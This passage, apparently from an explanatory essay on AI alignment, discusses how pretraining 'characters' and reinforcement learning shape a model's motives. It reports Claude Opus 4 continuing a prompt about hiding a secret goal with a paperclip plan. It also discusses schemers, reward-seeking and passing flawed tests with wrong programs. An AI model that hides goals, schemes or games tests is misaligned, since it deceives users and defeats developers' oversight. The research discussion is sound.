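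Simplicity still has a role in this account. Marks and colleagues argue that reusing a character is a simple way to fit the later training data, and that deep learning probably tends to reuse existing mechanisms rather than build new ones. Simplicity here is relative to what the pretrained model already contains. It favours characters in general over a goal-directed system built from nothing, but which character the model adopts depends largely on how often each one appears in the pretraining text and how well it matches the later training data.

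When Marks and colleagues began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Hubinger's argument might explain this by how short the goal is. Marks and colleagues attribute it to how common paperclips are in stories about dangerous AI, since they find it extremely implausible that later training rewarded such a goal. They also cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Program length measured from scratch wouldn't predict either effect.

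Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. Networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning can play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't always come from imitating characters. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training after pretraining would give models more opportunity to develop goal-directed behaviour that isn't imitation.

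### Motives that reinforcement learning rewards

The more a system's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, the more it matters which motives the rewards strengthen. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a rewarded action, so a motive gains influence if acting on it earns high reward. One can therefore predict a system's motives partly by behavioural selection, which means asking which motives would cause behaviour that gets them reinforced.

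Very different motives could earn a system the same amount of reward. It might want reward for its own sake, it might be a schemer, or it might have a patchwork of narrow motives, such as passing the tests on coding tasks and pleasing the grader on writing tasks.

The motive that developers intended may earn slightly less reward than another motive. For example, if a mistake in a coding task's tests means that only a wrong program passes, a system that tries to pass the tests will earn more reward than one that tries to do what the user wants. This resembles the watermark experiment, where the networks switched from the intended rule, which was right 85% of the time, to a more complicated one that fitted every label.

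In this account, simplicity is one of several factors that could favour one motive over others that earn similar rewards. A single general motive may take fewer parameters than a patchwork of motives, which favours both reward-seeking and scheming. The patchwork may be faster, because it needs less reasoning about how each action serves a distant end. Counting arguments, if sound, would favour schemers. Pretraining would favour motives common among the characters a model already imitates.

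How much these considerations matter depends on how strongly training pushes a model toward the highest reward. A model that never tries cheating on a test may keep the motives it had after pretraining, even if other motives would earn more reward. The fine-tuning experiments by Li and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues don't settle this, because the models were trained to imitate fixed examples and received no reward.
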